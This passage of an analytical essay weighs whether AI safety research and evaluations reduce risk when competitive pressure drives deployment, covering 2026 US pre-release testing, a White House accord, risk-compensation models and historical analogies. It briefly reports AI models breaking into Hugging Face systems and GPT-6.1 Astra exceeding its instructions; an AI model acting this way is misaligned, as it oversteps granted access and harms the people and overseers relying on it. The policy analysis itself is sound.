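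If officials had no adverse finding about GPT-5.6, they had changed the default for release. The company would previously have released the model unless someone found a reason not to, but now it had to wait until the government was satisfied. The accuracy of the tests then matters more, as it does under the drug-style regulation discussed earlier.

Outsiders can't judge how accurate these tests are. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the arrangement "voluntary" in name only and says the administration reportedly completed the testing framework in early August but did not publish it. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

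Critics object to the government's interventions for different reasons. Stratfor warns that limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) objects that a supposedly voluntary order had become a requirement to get approval in advance. Both objections depend on the premise that government action can change what companies deploy. The events of June suggest that it can, although each restriction on access lasted only weeks.

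### "Not going to be putting on brakes"

The administration reacted very differently to general warnings. On 13 September, the day after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, reporters asked Trump whether it should do so or face regulation. Trump said "we can put guardrails" but named none. He also said that "negative forces" were warning about things that would not happen and that "whoever wins AI wins". ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) also quotes Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, who wanted some safety measures but considered losing the edge over China a national security threat. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) judged significant legislation unlikely before a major incident.

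Trump repeated the argument after meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, in Washington later that month. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold talks on AI by November. But Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", because it was leading China by a lot and intended to keep its lead. He put that lead at a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

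That claim weakens the argument it was meant to support. With a 12-month lead, American companies could pause for three months and still be nine months ahead, even if Chinese companies carried on at full speed. China could overtake only if the pause was long or the lead was much shorter than Trump believed. The remark about things that won't happen suggests a simpler explanation, that Trump thought the danger was small. A more convincing warning may still persuade someone who thinks that to act, but not someone who has decided that losing to China would be worse than any accident.

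### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the one-page accord as deliberately light-touch and sees it as Washington's response to an alarming run of AI safety failures.

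The companies promise four layers of controls and audits, in wording quoted in Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and prevent models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
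3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The promise about hacking matches what OpenAI's models had done to Hugging Face in July, so the signatories were responding at least partly to real incidents. But the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", contains no penalties and no limit on speed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method. The companies promise to fix problems, but they don't name any test result that would delay a release.

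The Accord explicitly promises safety assurance, describing its four layers as a way to give companies, their customers and the public confidence that the technology is working as intended. But a company could choose an undemanding auditor, receive a critical report, begin repairs and still launch on the planned date. Legislators might then be falsely assured if the existence of audits persuaded them that a law was unnecessary. The signatories did accept that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law over time. Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

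Audits could still affect decisions, because a board committee that has received a written warning will find it harder to claim ignorance later. In Gan's race model, audits reduce the risk even without a speed limit, but far less than they would with one.

### Would China carry on?

Rendall and colleagues question a common assumption in the case against slowing down, that China would continue regardless. They doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, since its leaders, at least in public, neither talk nor obviously behave as if it were. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people associated with the United States created and promoted almost all of the story about such a race. They also point out that the US government has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd in an all-out race. But they warn that China may start racing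 if it becomes convinced that the United States is racing.

Xi said during the September summit that AI must always remain under human control, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Leaders can make such statements without acting on them, so Chinese developers' actions are better evidence.

To limit misuse, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The company gave up some capability for safety while trying to catch up with American rivals, in a field where customers compare test scores.

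The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement, and the new model was still far better at hacking. Moonshot also published the weights on 4 November, so anyone with enough skill and computing power could then try to train the missing abilities back in. Anthropic had responded to a similar danger by restricting who could use Mythos, which would have been impossible if it had published the weights.

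By early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on one independent index, so the precaution had not made it uncompetitive. The case is evidence against the claim that Chinese developers will take no precaution that disadvantages them, and part of the argument for racing depends on that claim. It does not establish that Moonshot would delay a model or keep its weights private because of a bad test.

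### Could an atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

States have raced to develop a dangerous technology before, and in one case the people in charge considered whether a single test might end human life. In the summer of 1942, when American physicists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an explosion could fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. Each fusion would release more energy, and if that heated the surrounding air enough to cause further fusions, the fire would spread through the whole atmosphere.

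Robert Oppenheimer, who was leading the discussions, took the problem seriously enough to travel to Michigan to consult Arthur Compton, one of the project's directors. Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think such a fire was impossible. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later set out the full argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a Los Alamos report dated August 1946, a year after the test.

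"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" compared the energy that fusion would add to a region of hot air with the energy that the region would lose as radiation. The reaction could spread only if the gain exceeded the loss. Even with assumptions that exaggerated how readily nitrogen would fuse, the loss was greater at every temperature. The report described as "the only disquieting feature" that the ratio of loss to gain fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. No bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to anything like that temperature, and even if one did, a further effect was expected to remove energy. The report concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but recommended more work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

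Compton recalled the standard for going ahead in two ways. In his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, he wrote that nobody should ever make the bombs without a firm and reliable conclusion that they could not explode the air or the sea. In a 1959 interview with the novelist Pearl Buck, he put the limit at about a three-in-a-million chance of such a disaster, and Buck reported that the calculated risk was slightly lower. Bethe later rejected this account, insisting that the calculation had ruled out the disaster and had not produced any such probability.

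Even if Compton did have such a limit in mind, the calculation could hardly have met it. *Probing the Improbable* (Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, 2010) explains that when an argument puts the risk of a disaster extremely low, most of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, and scientific arguments are wrong far more often than three times in a million. American weapons scientists made a serious error of this kind in 1954, when they assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing to the Castle Bravo explosion. The bomb was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted.

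If the 1942 safety calculations had shown a greater risk, the Trinity test would probably not have gone ahead. The physicists had not yet built anything, the disaster would have killed them and their families too, and a German bomb could not have been worse than that. Compton remembered thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity, which is the opposite of the view expressed by "Better dead than Red".

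An ambiguous doubt in July 1945 might have had less effect. Germany had surrendered in May, so the race that had justified the project was over, yet the work went on. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was a rare exception, having left when it became clear that Germany had no bomb. President Truman wanted a result in time for a conference with Stalin. Someone who found a gap in the calculation then would have had to persuade the army to halt a finished weapon.

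The managers thoroughly investigated the danger that would have killed them, but they responded only partly to a lesser one. Project staff had warned that fallout could reach people living nearby. The test director waited an hour and a half for rain to pass, and the army had vehicles ready for an evacuation. But nobody warned the residents or moved them beforehand, because the test was secret.

### Waiting for the vaccine trials

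The race for a Covid-19 vaccine in 2020 allows a more direct comparison, because some competitors waited for the main safety evidence and others did not. Governments wanted to save lives and reopen their economies, and some also wanted the prestige of being first. Russia approved its vaccine on 11 August, after testing it on 76 people and before the large trial had begun. It named the vaccine Sputnik V, after the Soviet satellite that reached space before any American one. China had allowed its armed forces to use one vaccine in June, and it began giving others to selected workers before their large trials had finished.

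Western governments and companies were under similar pressure. Trump repeatedly suggested that a vaccine might be ready before the presidential election on 3 November. But on 8 September the chief executives of nine companies, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, pledged to seek approval only after a large trial had shown their vaccine to be safe and effective. In October the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a requirement to follow at least half the participants for two months after their final dose. The White House had resisted this, and Trump called it a "political hit job" because it ruled out approval before the election.

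Pfizer announced its first results six days after the vote, applied for emergency authorisation on 20 November and received it on 11 December. Adverse evidence also delayed AstraZeneca, whose American trial stopped for more than six weeks after a participant in Britain fell ill, while its competitors carried on.

The Russian vaccine turned out to work, with an efficacy of 91.6% in interim results from about 20,000 people, which *The Lancet* published in February 2021. Russia had approved it without the evidence to know that, and might have approved a bad vaccine just as easily. It also lost public trust, since about six in ten Russians told the Levada Center, a polling organisation, that month that they did not want the vaccine.

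The Western companies waited for several reasons. The FDA could legally refuse authorisation, and it had published its requirements before anyone knew the results, so politicians could not easily lower the standard to fit them. Senior officials were willing to defend that standard. Peter Marks, who oversaw vaccines at the agency, said in August that he would resign if it approved a vaccine that did not work. The companies also knew that healthy people would refuse a vaccine they did not trust, so a premature approval could have ruined the product.

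Governments also made it easier for companies to wait for trial results. They paid for factories to produce doses while the trials were still running, which saved months without weakening the evidence. The United States had ordered 100 million doses from Pfizer but would pay only if the vaccine was authorised. A company that already had a buyer and could not deliver without approval had much less to gain from announcing a vaccine first.

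American AI policy in 2026 reproduced only part of this. In June the government kept models from the public, but it had published no standard that they had to meet. The Accord called for companies to arrange audits, but did not make release depend on passing them. AI developers also lack the vaccine makers' strongest commercial reason to wait, which was that people who doubted a vaccine could decline it. Most of the people at risk from a dangerous AI system will not be its customers, so they cannot decline it in the same way.

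## If deployment goes ahead regardless, is genuine risk reduction worthless too?

Genuine risk reduction can still be worth a great deal when deployment goes ahead regardless. A safeguard makes a system less dangerous whatever its developer believes, whereas tests and warnings achieve nothing if nobody acts on them. But the developer has to use the safeguard, and the pressure that leads a company to ignore a test may also lead it to reject anything that takes time or reduces performance.

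The claim that risk reduction is worthless rests on two premises:

1. Race pressure settles whether and when a developer deploys, so safety research cannot change that decision.
2. Safety research reduces risk only by changing that decision.

If the premises were true, safety research would make no difference to risk, whether its results are right or wrong. Premise 1 is false as a general rule, since OpenAI and Anthropic both held models back in 2026. But it may be true of some developers or some decisions, and in those cases the conclusion depends on premise 2.

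### Research that only informs the decision

Premise 2 is true of an evaluation whose only use is to inform the decision to release. Suppose a developer is certain to deploy a system that has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance stays at 10% whether the evaluation wrongly clears the system or correctly identifies a danger that the developer then ignores. The evaluation's accuracy therefore doesn't affect the risk.

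*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar point about the whole field. It compares the capability frontier, meaning how far AI has advanced, with a "safety range" that widens as safety research progresses. Evaluators track both, but evaluation loses much of its value if developers won't hold back when evaluators find that the frontier is about to leave the safety range. Safety researchers put much of their effort into evaluation, so a large part of the field's work would be worth far less if premise 1 were true everywhere.

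However, evaluations can still reduce risk for the developer described earlier that deploys by default. A pass doesn't change its decision, since it would have deployed anyway, but a fail still prevents some disasters. Evidence that clean results never cause a release therefore doesn't show that evaluations have no effect.

The opposite combination is worse. Suppose a company's leaders accept good test results and explain away bad ones. They release 50% of untested systems, 50% of systems that fail a test and 90% of those that pass. If one system in ten is dangerous and the test misses four in ten of those, testing raises the probability of catastrophe from 5% to 6.6%. False assurance increases the risk, and warnings don't reduce it because the company releases failed systems as often as untested ones. Assurance and warnings both have no effect only if the company behaves the same way after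 a pass, after a fail and without a test.

The developer may not be the only decision-maker, as the forced withdrawal of Fable 5 showed. A government that acts on warnings can also be misled by a false pass, so the argument has to be made separately for each decision-maker.

### Research that changes the system

Premise 2 is false for research that changes the system itself. Suppose a developer uses a new training method that cuts the risk of catastrophe by 30%. Even if the developer releases the system on the same day to the same customers, and its leaders never read a safety report, the risk falls from 10% to 7%.

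Competition may determine that a company releases a model in October, but not how engineers train it, which of its actions they monitor or how well they isolate it from the internet. The argument overlooks this by assuming that a fixed decision to deploy also fixes what the company deploys. The filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5, for example, would keep working even if executives paid no attention to it.

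One piece of research can work through both channels. Interpretability researchers who find signs of deception in a model might persuade a company to delay it, or they might show engineers what to fix before a fixed launch date. Engineers also need evaluations to develop better training methods, because they have to measure deception to know whether a method reduces it. An evaluation that doesn't influence the release may therefore still make the system safer. Whether premise 2 is true of a project depends on what people will do with the results, and the project's label is a poor guide to that.

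The 30% figure is only an illustration. As *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out, nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces hazard. The objection to premise 2 doesn't depend on the exact figure, but the value of any real project does.

### Will a company that ignores tests use a safeguard?

A defender of the original claim can reply that a new method protects nobody until a developer adopts it, and a company too hurried to act on a test may also be too hurried to install a safeguard. If there is only a 20% chance that the developer in the example adopts the new method, the expected risk is 0.2 × 7% + 0.8 × 10%, or 9.4%, which is a reduction of 0.6 percentage points instead of the 3 points from certain adoption.

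Researchers call the cost of making a system safer the "safety tax". *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competitors that divide their spending between safety, which determines the probability of a disaster, and performance, which determines how well they compete. A competitor that spends more on safety therefore has less to spend on performance.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists low willingness or ability to bear this tax among the problems that could defeat several alignment methods at once. Its extreme example is a policy of building only AI as capable as that of 2010. Such systems could not cause a catastrophe, but more capable ones are so useful that many developers would build them anyway.

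A shared weakness of this kind matters because developers hope to rely on several layers of defence. Suppose a company has a 20% chance of adopting each of five safeguards. If it decides on each independently, there is a 33% chance that it adopts none. If a single attitude to cost determines all five decisions, the chance is 80%, and a sixth safeguard would not help much.

The adoption objection makes direct research less valuable, but the research would be worthless only if developers never adopted any of it. Race pressure makes developers less willing to delay deployment, but some precautions cause little delay. In Gan's model, a racing lab accepts a month's delay only in return for a large cut in hazard, but by the same reasoning it should accept a day's delay for a cut roughly a thirtieth as large. A company that would refuse to wait three months because of a test result may still be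 willing to install a filter that takes its engineers an afternoon.

### Cheap, costly and profitable safeguards

For a company under pressure, a weak safeguard that costs little can reduce expected risk more than a strong one that costs a lot, because the company is more likely to adopt it. Suppose the risk starts at 10%. If one method would halve the risk but the company has only a 10% chance of adopting it, the expected risk falls to 9.5%. If another would remove just a tenth of the risk but the company has a 90% chance of adopting it, the expected risk falls to 9.1%.

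Researchers can therefore reduce risk by making an existing safeguard easier to adopt. If they raised the chance that developers adopt the original method, which cuts risk by 30%, from 20% to 80%, expected risk would fall from 9.4% to 7.6% even though the method would be no more effective.

Some current safeguards are a considerable burden on developers. OpenAI devoted computing power to extra monitoring in August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and the alarming test result for Astra, but a developer that cared about neither might have used that power for research. Anthropic's filter for Fable 5 burdens the company in a different way, because customers notice when it blocks their harmless requests.

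Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* calls the loss of product usefulness an important predictor of whether a safety measure is politically feasible within a company, but perhaps not the main one. A measure that barely reduces usefulness could still fail if it needs several departments to agree, or if adopting it would amount to admitting an earlier mistake.

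Other safeguards make commercial sense. Customers want an agent that stays within its instructions, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to stop GPT-6.1 Astra from exceeding them. Even a developer with no interest in safety would adopt such a safeguard. But that developer would probably also have funded the research, so an outsider who does it first can take credit only for the time saved. If the company would have found the same method six months later, the outsider has contributed six months of lower risk.

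Profitable safeguards can also encourage people to use a system more widely. *Notes on risk compensation*, a forum post, suggests this may have happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. The method makes models more reliable, which may have made some labs comfortable releasing models that are more capable and so perhaps more dangerous.

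### How competitors turn safety into performance

Suppose researchers discover how to align many AI systems with little loss of performance and explain the method to every company, but a few years later the systems that companies deploy are just as dangerous as before. Modeling Cooperation, which built an interactive version of the safety-performance tradeoff model of AI competition, uses this story to introduce risk compensation. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe developed the model, which is also available as GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*.

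In the model, a company can get more performance by accepting more risk. If no disaster happens, the extra performance makes it more likely to beat its rivals. A safety breakthrough lowers the risk at every level of performance, but it also lets the company increase performance without taking more risk than it accepted before. If the company does this, its rivals fall behind unless they do the same.

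In the running example, the breakthrough would reduce the risk from 10% to 7% if companies kept performance the same. If they raise performance until the risk is 8.5%, they offset half the gain. If they raise it until the risk is back at 10%, they offset all of the gain, and the systems are more capable but no safer. The risk could even exceed 10%, but Modeling Cooperation consider this highly unlikely in practice. It requires a safety improvement that applies at every level of performance and a particular formula for deciding who wins.

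The result is different for companies at the performance boundary, where further performance gains are prohibitively expensive. These companies have already taken all the risk that could help them win. A safety breakthrough gives them no cheap way to improve performance, so the risk falls from 10% to 7% and stays there.

Companies that don't care about safety are likely to be at this boundary, because only cost limits how far they push. Companies that care somewhat are more likely to be short of it. They may use a small safety improvement to gain performance instead, and only an improvement large enough to bring them to the boundary is sure to make them safer. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety improvements may be most useful when companies are not safety-conscious.

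Warnings are useless when a developer will deploy regardless of the danger, but a safeguard keeps its full benefit if the developer adopts it. Risk compensation doesn't occur, because the developer had no restraint to relax.

This conclusion holds only if the boundary stays where it is. Modeling Cooperation acknowledge that a safety improvement might lead researchers to develop technologies that make higher performance affordable. Even indifferent companies would then show some risk compensation, though probably less than careful ones.

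### Risk compensation without a rival

Competition makes risk compensation worse, but a single developer may do it too. *Notes on risk compensation* models a lab that chooses how capable a system to deploy. Let C be the system's capability, S the amount of safety work that others have done, and k the value the lab places on deploying nothing. The lab gets C + k if it avoids a catastrophe, which happens with probability e^(−C/S), so it chooses C to maximise e^(−C/S) × (C + k).

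The lab's best choice of capability is C = S − k, or zero if S is smaller than k. Above that point, each extra unit of safety work leads to an extra unit of capability. If k is zero, the probability of avoiding a catastrophe stays at e^(−1), or 37%, however much safety work anyone does. If k is positive, safety work makes a catastrophe more likely, because a lab that would have deployed nothing now deploys something.

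However, the lab can't raise capability without limit. The table below assumes that k = 1 and that the lab's capability can't exceed 4.

| Safety work (S) | Capability the lab chooses (C) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% |
| 5 | 4 (the maximum) | 55% |
| 10 | 4 | 33% |
| 40 | 4 | 10% |

Safety work increases the risk until the lab is deploying as much as it can, and reduces it after that. *Notes on risk compensation* compares this to flight. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them and there would be fewer crashes. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further improvements made each flight much less likely to crash.

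False assurance can add to the danger from risk compensation without changing this pattern. Suppose k is zero, and the lab thinks that others have done twice as much safety work as they really have. It will choose twice the capability, and the probability of avoiding a catastrophe will fall from 37% to about 14%. More safety work would still have no effect, because the lab would keep overestimating it by a factor of two.

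The percentages depend on the formula for survival, and the post does not say how strong the effect is for AI. It also does not account for crowding out, in which a lab does less safety work of its own because outsiders have done more.

One commenter on the post doubted that the effect mattered yet, because developers were not showing "meaningful restraint". If everyone is already going as fast as possible, safety work is simply good. The pauses and delays of 2026 suggest that the leading companies now hold back at least a little, so they have some room to compensate for safety work by going faster.

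Better misuse filters, for example, will allow Anthropic to resume the general releases it has put on hold. The models may well be safe enough by then, but someone who improves the filters can't take credit for the full reduction in risk, because without the improvement Anthropic might have kept the models off the market longer.

### Why a safety gain may do more good between enemies

Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe reach a matching result for states in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In their model, states decide whether to deploy a technology before learning how to minimise its risks. If rivals are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, risk compensation weakens or reverses the benefit of making those technologies safer. A safety insight is more likely to reduce total risk when rivals are more hostile, because hostile states are more likely to be deploying those technologies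 already.

In a simplified example, a state can deploy a harmless version of a technology, with a 40% chance of winning, or a powerful version, with a 70% chance of winning if it causes no disaster. As in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a disaster counts as a loss of 1 and a rival's victory as a loss equal to the enmity. Safety research cuts the powerful version's risk of disaster from 20% to 8%.

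| Enmity | Expected loss, harmless version | Expected loss, powerful version: before → after | State's choice: before → after | Risk of disaster: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.27 → 0.16 | Harmless → powerful | 0% → 8% |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.39 → 0.30 | Powerful → powerful | 20% → 8% |

The same research creates a danger between mild rivals but removes more than half of the danger between bitter enemies. This doesn't make hostility preferable, because bitter enemies were in far greater danger before the research and are no safer than mild rivals after it.

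The size of the improvement also matters. If research had made the powerful version in the example completely safe, neither state would have faced any risk. Stafford and colleagues' result is therefore a reason for caution about partial improvements to technologies that cautious states are holding back, but it gives little reason to avoid improving technologies already in use.

In Tan's race, the size of a shared catastrophe doesn't affect the decision to deploy, but the probability that the system is safe does. As that probability rises, competitors are willing to deploy for a smaller prize, so some risk compensation could occur even in a race that looks reckless. Fudenberg and Koh find an opposite effect, in which faster safety progress makes firms more willing to pace themselves.

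### How large is the offset?

No one seems to have measured risk compensation among AI developers. The nearest thing to an estimate comes from Gan's model of three racing labs, where the risk starts at 75%. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept their original speed, the risk would fall to 63%. But in the model the labs speed up, raising the share of their computing power that they use for capability research from 50% to 61%. The risk then falls only to 66%, so the speedup cancels about a quarter of the reduction.

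When safety research is 50% more productive, the labs offset about a third of the risk reduction by speeding up. When it is twice as productive, they offset slightly less, 29%, because they have reached the maximum of 95% and can't speed up any more. The performance boundary limits offsetting in the same way in the safety-performance tradeoff model. With four or five labs, Gan's competitors are at the maximum from the start, so they should offset little or none of the benefit of a better safeguard.

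If developers in the running example offset 30% of the risk reduction, the risk would be 7.9% instead of 7%, though Gan's percentages are only illustrative.

Researchers have studied risk compensation in driving for much longer. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled out the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) also found some offsetting, but the direct effect of the safety devices seemed to be much larger. Some later data on airbags and antilock brakes fit a larger offset, so the question is not fully settled.

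Evidence from other everyday precautions mostly suggests that risk compensation is small or partial. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a review of earlier meta-analyses, describes one whose results barely changed after adjustment for possible risk compensation. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* concludes that people come closer to someone wearing a mask, but that this offsets at most part of the protection.

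Motor racing is a closer parallel to an AI race, and the offsets there are larger. *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) found that drivers in NASCAR, the American stock car series, drove more recklessly as their cars became safer. Total injuries still fell, according to Jayski's *Study* (2007), a news item about the research. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* (Potter, 2011) estimated that safety changes in Formula One from 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, which is a full offset.

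*Notes on risk compensation* offers an explanation for the difference. An ordinary driver gains little by going slightly faster, but a racing driver may win by doing so. AI developers are in a similar position if a small lead brings them customers or investment.

AI developers are less like racing drivers in another way, because drivers may die in their own crashes, while a company bears only part of the harm its system could do to the world. If fear of that harm wasn't restraining the company much, a safeguard would relieve little fear, so extra risk-taking should offset less of the safeguard's benefit.

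Risk compensation can also move danger from one group to another. *Rubbin' Is Racin'* (Pope and Tollison, 2010) found that a major NASCAR safety rule led to more accidents on the track and more risk to spectators and pit crews. A count of injured drivers would have missed the added risk to others. An AI safeguard could have a similar effect. If it protected a company's customers well enough, the company might give its agents more freedom, and those agents might then harm people who had never used them.

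Compensation also takes time. A new safeguard gives its full benefit until developers release something more capable. That delay is good for safety, but it makes the offset hard to measure because many other things will have changed by the time a company releases its next model. On present evidence, a partial offset is most likely, but the Formula One result is a reason not to rule out a full one.

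### Which research helps with which developer?

Adoption and risk compensation tend to pull in opposite directions. Indifferent developers compensate least but are least willing to pay for a safeguard. Developers that care about safety will pay more, but they may take some of the benefit as performance. The effects combine in one formula:

Risk with the new method = p × [1 − u × r × (1 − c)]

Here p is the original risk, u is the probability that the developer adopts the method, r is the share of the risk the method removes, and c is the share of that reduction the developer offsets.

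This example again uses p = 10% and r = 30%. An indifferent developer might adopt an easy-to-use method with probability 0.9 and a burdensome one with probability 0.1, and offset none of the risk reduction. Its risk would fall to 7.3% with the easy method, but only to 9.7% with the burdensome one. A developer that balances safety against performance might adopt either method with probability 0.9 but offset half the risk reduction, which gives a risk of about 8.7% in both cases. On these assumptions, the easy method reduces risk more at the indifferent developer, while the burdensome one reduces it more at the developer that weighs safety.

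The table extends the comparison to a developer that holds a system back until it has good evidence of safety.

| Kind of research | Developer that ignores safety | Developer that balances safety against performance | Developer that waits for good evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation used only to decide on release | No effect, whether right or wrong | Warnings can reduce risk, and false passes can add to it | Makes releases possible, so each false pass adds risk |
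| Costly safeguard | Little effect, because the developer rarely adopts it | Reduces risk, less whatever the developer takes as performance | Makes the system safer, but may lead to a release that would not have happened |
| Cheap safeguard | Largest benefit, with little or no offset | Reduces risk, with a partial offset | Same as for a costly safeguard |
| Safeguard that improves the product | Outside research helps mainly by making it available sooner | Same, but wider use may offset some of the gain | Same, but it may also bring a release forward |
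| Making an existing safeguard cheaper | Large benefit if the developer then adopts it | Some benefit, mainly where cost had prevented adoption | Little benefit, because the developer would have paid anyway |

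## What follows for someone who cannot tell whether deployment responds?

A safety project's value depends on how the developer using it decides what to deploy, and the researcher or funder choosing the project often can't tell how that developer decides. Suppose a funder is considering a test that misses four in ten dangerous systems. The company that will use it is either the developer that deploys by default but stops after half of failed tests, or the one that deploys only systems that pass. By the earlier figures, the test lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.03 at the first company and raises it by 0.04 at the second. A funder who thinks the company is 60% likely to be the first kind should expect the test to reduce risk slightly. At 55%, the funder should expect it to increase risk slightly, and nobody knows enough about AI companies to tell whether 60% or 55% is the better estimate.

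### When a single probability is too precise

In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Jesse Clifton describes a friend who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847. Most people would find that silly, and Clifton concludes that the real dispute is about how imprecise a belief should be in each case. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni (2025) asks whether we must always judge one outcome more likely than another, less likely or equally likely, or may sometimes answer "none of the above".

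Imprecise credences allow that answer. They represent a person's beliefs with a set of probability functions when the evidence doesn't single one out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares the set to a committee in which each member has one precise opinion. The funder's committee might have a member for every figure from 40% to 80%.

Under a rule called maximality, one option is better than another only if it has higher expected value under every function in the set. Funding the test has higher expected value than not funding it under some of the funder's functions and lower under others, so neither option is better. This is different from indifference. Any small improvement to the test would lead an indifferent funder to fund it, but here neither option would be better even if the test missed 39% of dangerous systems instead of 40%.

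Some kinds of uncertainty make no difference under this rule. Suppose the funder knows that the company is the mixed developer and that the test misses two in ten dangerous systems, but thinks the share of systems that are dangerous could be anywhere from 5% to 20%. The risk is then 2.5% to 10% without the test and 2.1% to 8.4% with it. Although the ranges overlap, every member of the committee agrees that the test reduces risk.

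### The case for suspending judgement

DiGiovanni applies maximality to altruism in general. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets out the argument in three premises:

1. To prefer one action to another for the good of everyone, we must expect that an ideal reasoner, who could add up all the consequences, would give it higher expected value.
2. If our picture of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no grounds to expect the ideal reasoner's figure to be higher, lower or equal.
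3. Our picture is that coarse, because some consequences have never occurred to us and we can describe others only in outline.

It follows that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer either safety work or inaction. People can still choose between them for other reasons, such as honesty or compassion.

In a 2025 example, DiGiovanni considers a technical project meant to make an AI takeover less likely. He guesses that it would change the probability of a takeover by between −0.02 and +0.01. The project might work as intended, but it might also speed up AI development or make companies that adopt its methods complacent about misaligned systems. DiGiovanni calls the figures wild guesses, so they illustrate how it could be unclear whether the project raises or lowers the risk, but they don't establish that it is unclear.

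Knowing that the project makes a takeover less likely would not be enough for him either. With the probability of takeover two percentage points lower, the project's overall effect is still +0.0058 under one set of guesses and −0.0122 under another. The two sets differ only in the value they give a future run by well-meaning people, which is well above the value of a future run by AI in the first set and well below it in the second. Someone who is sure that an AI takeover would be far worse than the alternative can ignore this uncertainty, but still has to deal with the worry about complacency.

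### Do best guesses do better?

Several critics reply that people who commit to a best guess make better decisions than people who leave their beliefs imprecise. DiGiovanni answers that this argument is circular, because claiming that best guesses do better on average requires weighting each kind of decision, and those weights amount to a precise probability distribution.

Some critics add that forecasters beat chance on hard geopolitical questions, so our guesses about the effects of our actions are probably slightly better than chance too. DiGiovanni replies that we have no direct evidence that this holds for an action's total consequences, and that our guesses may reflect which possibilities happened to occur to us. His reply is weaker for a narrow question, such as how often a test misses a dangerous system, because evaluators can check some of those guesses by running the test on systems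 they already know to be dangerous.

*The Learning Trap*, a forum essay from July 2026, uses simulations to compare the two approaches. In one-off choices, best guesses did no better than coin flips, but over time agents that explored did better than agents that abstained. This result favours experimenting when mistakes are survivable. A funder can learn from a test that wrongly clears a chatbot, but perhaps not from one that wrongly clears a system able to cause a global catastrophe.

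*Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) gives an older argument against imprecise probabilities. Suppose someone offers you two bets, one after the other. On the first, you win $15 if an event doesn't happen and lose $10 if it does. The second reverses these outcomes. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit, but someone whose probabilities for the event range from 30% to 70% may turn down each one. Replying to a similar argument, DiGiovanni says it depends on a questionable principle that people must judge each choice without regard to their earlier ones. Someone who remembers refusing the first bet could accept the second for that reason. He adds that such arguments don't establish which option has better consequences.

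Other critics accept that our actions have unknown effects but expect the good and bad ones to cancel out. DiGiovanni objects that not knowing whether the good or the bad effects are larger doesn't make them exactly equal. When we discover a new effect, we also learn something about the effects we haven't discovered, so we can no longer expect those to cancel out. Robi Rahman commented that this was great news, because we could correct our estimates in the direction of the new information and act on them. DiGiovanni answered that the information points in several directions and that it is unclear how to combine it.

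The reply that the effects cancel out is mostly irrelevant to false assurance. We know that false passes raise risk and that heeded warnings lower it. We don't know how large either effect is, but that doesn't make them equal.

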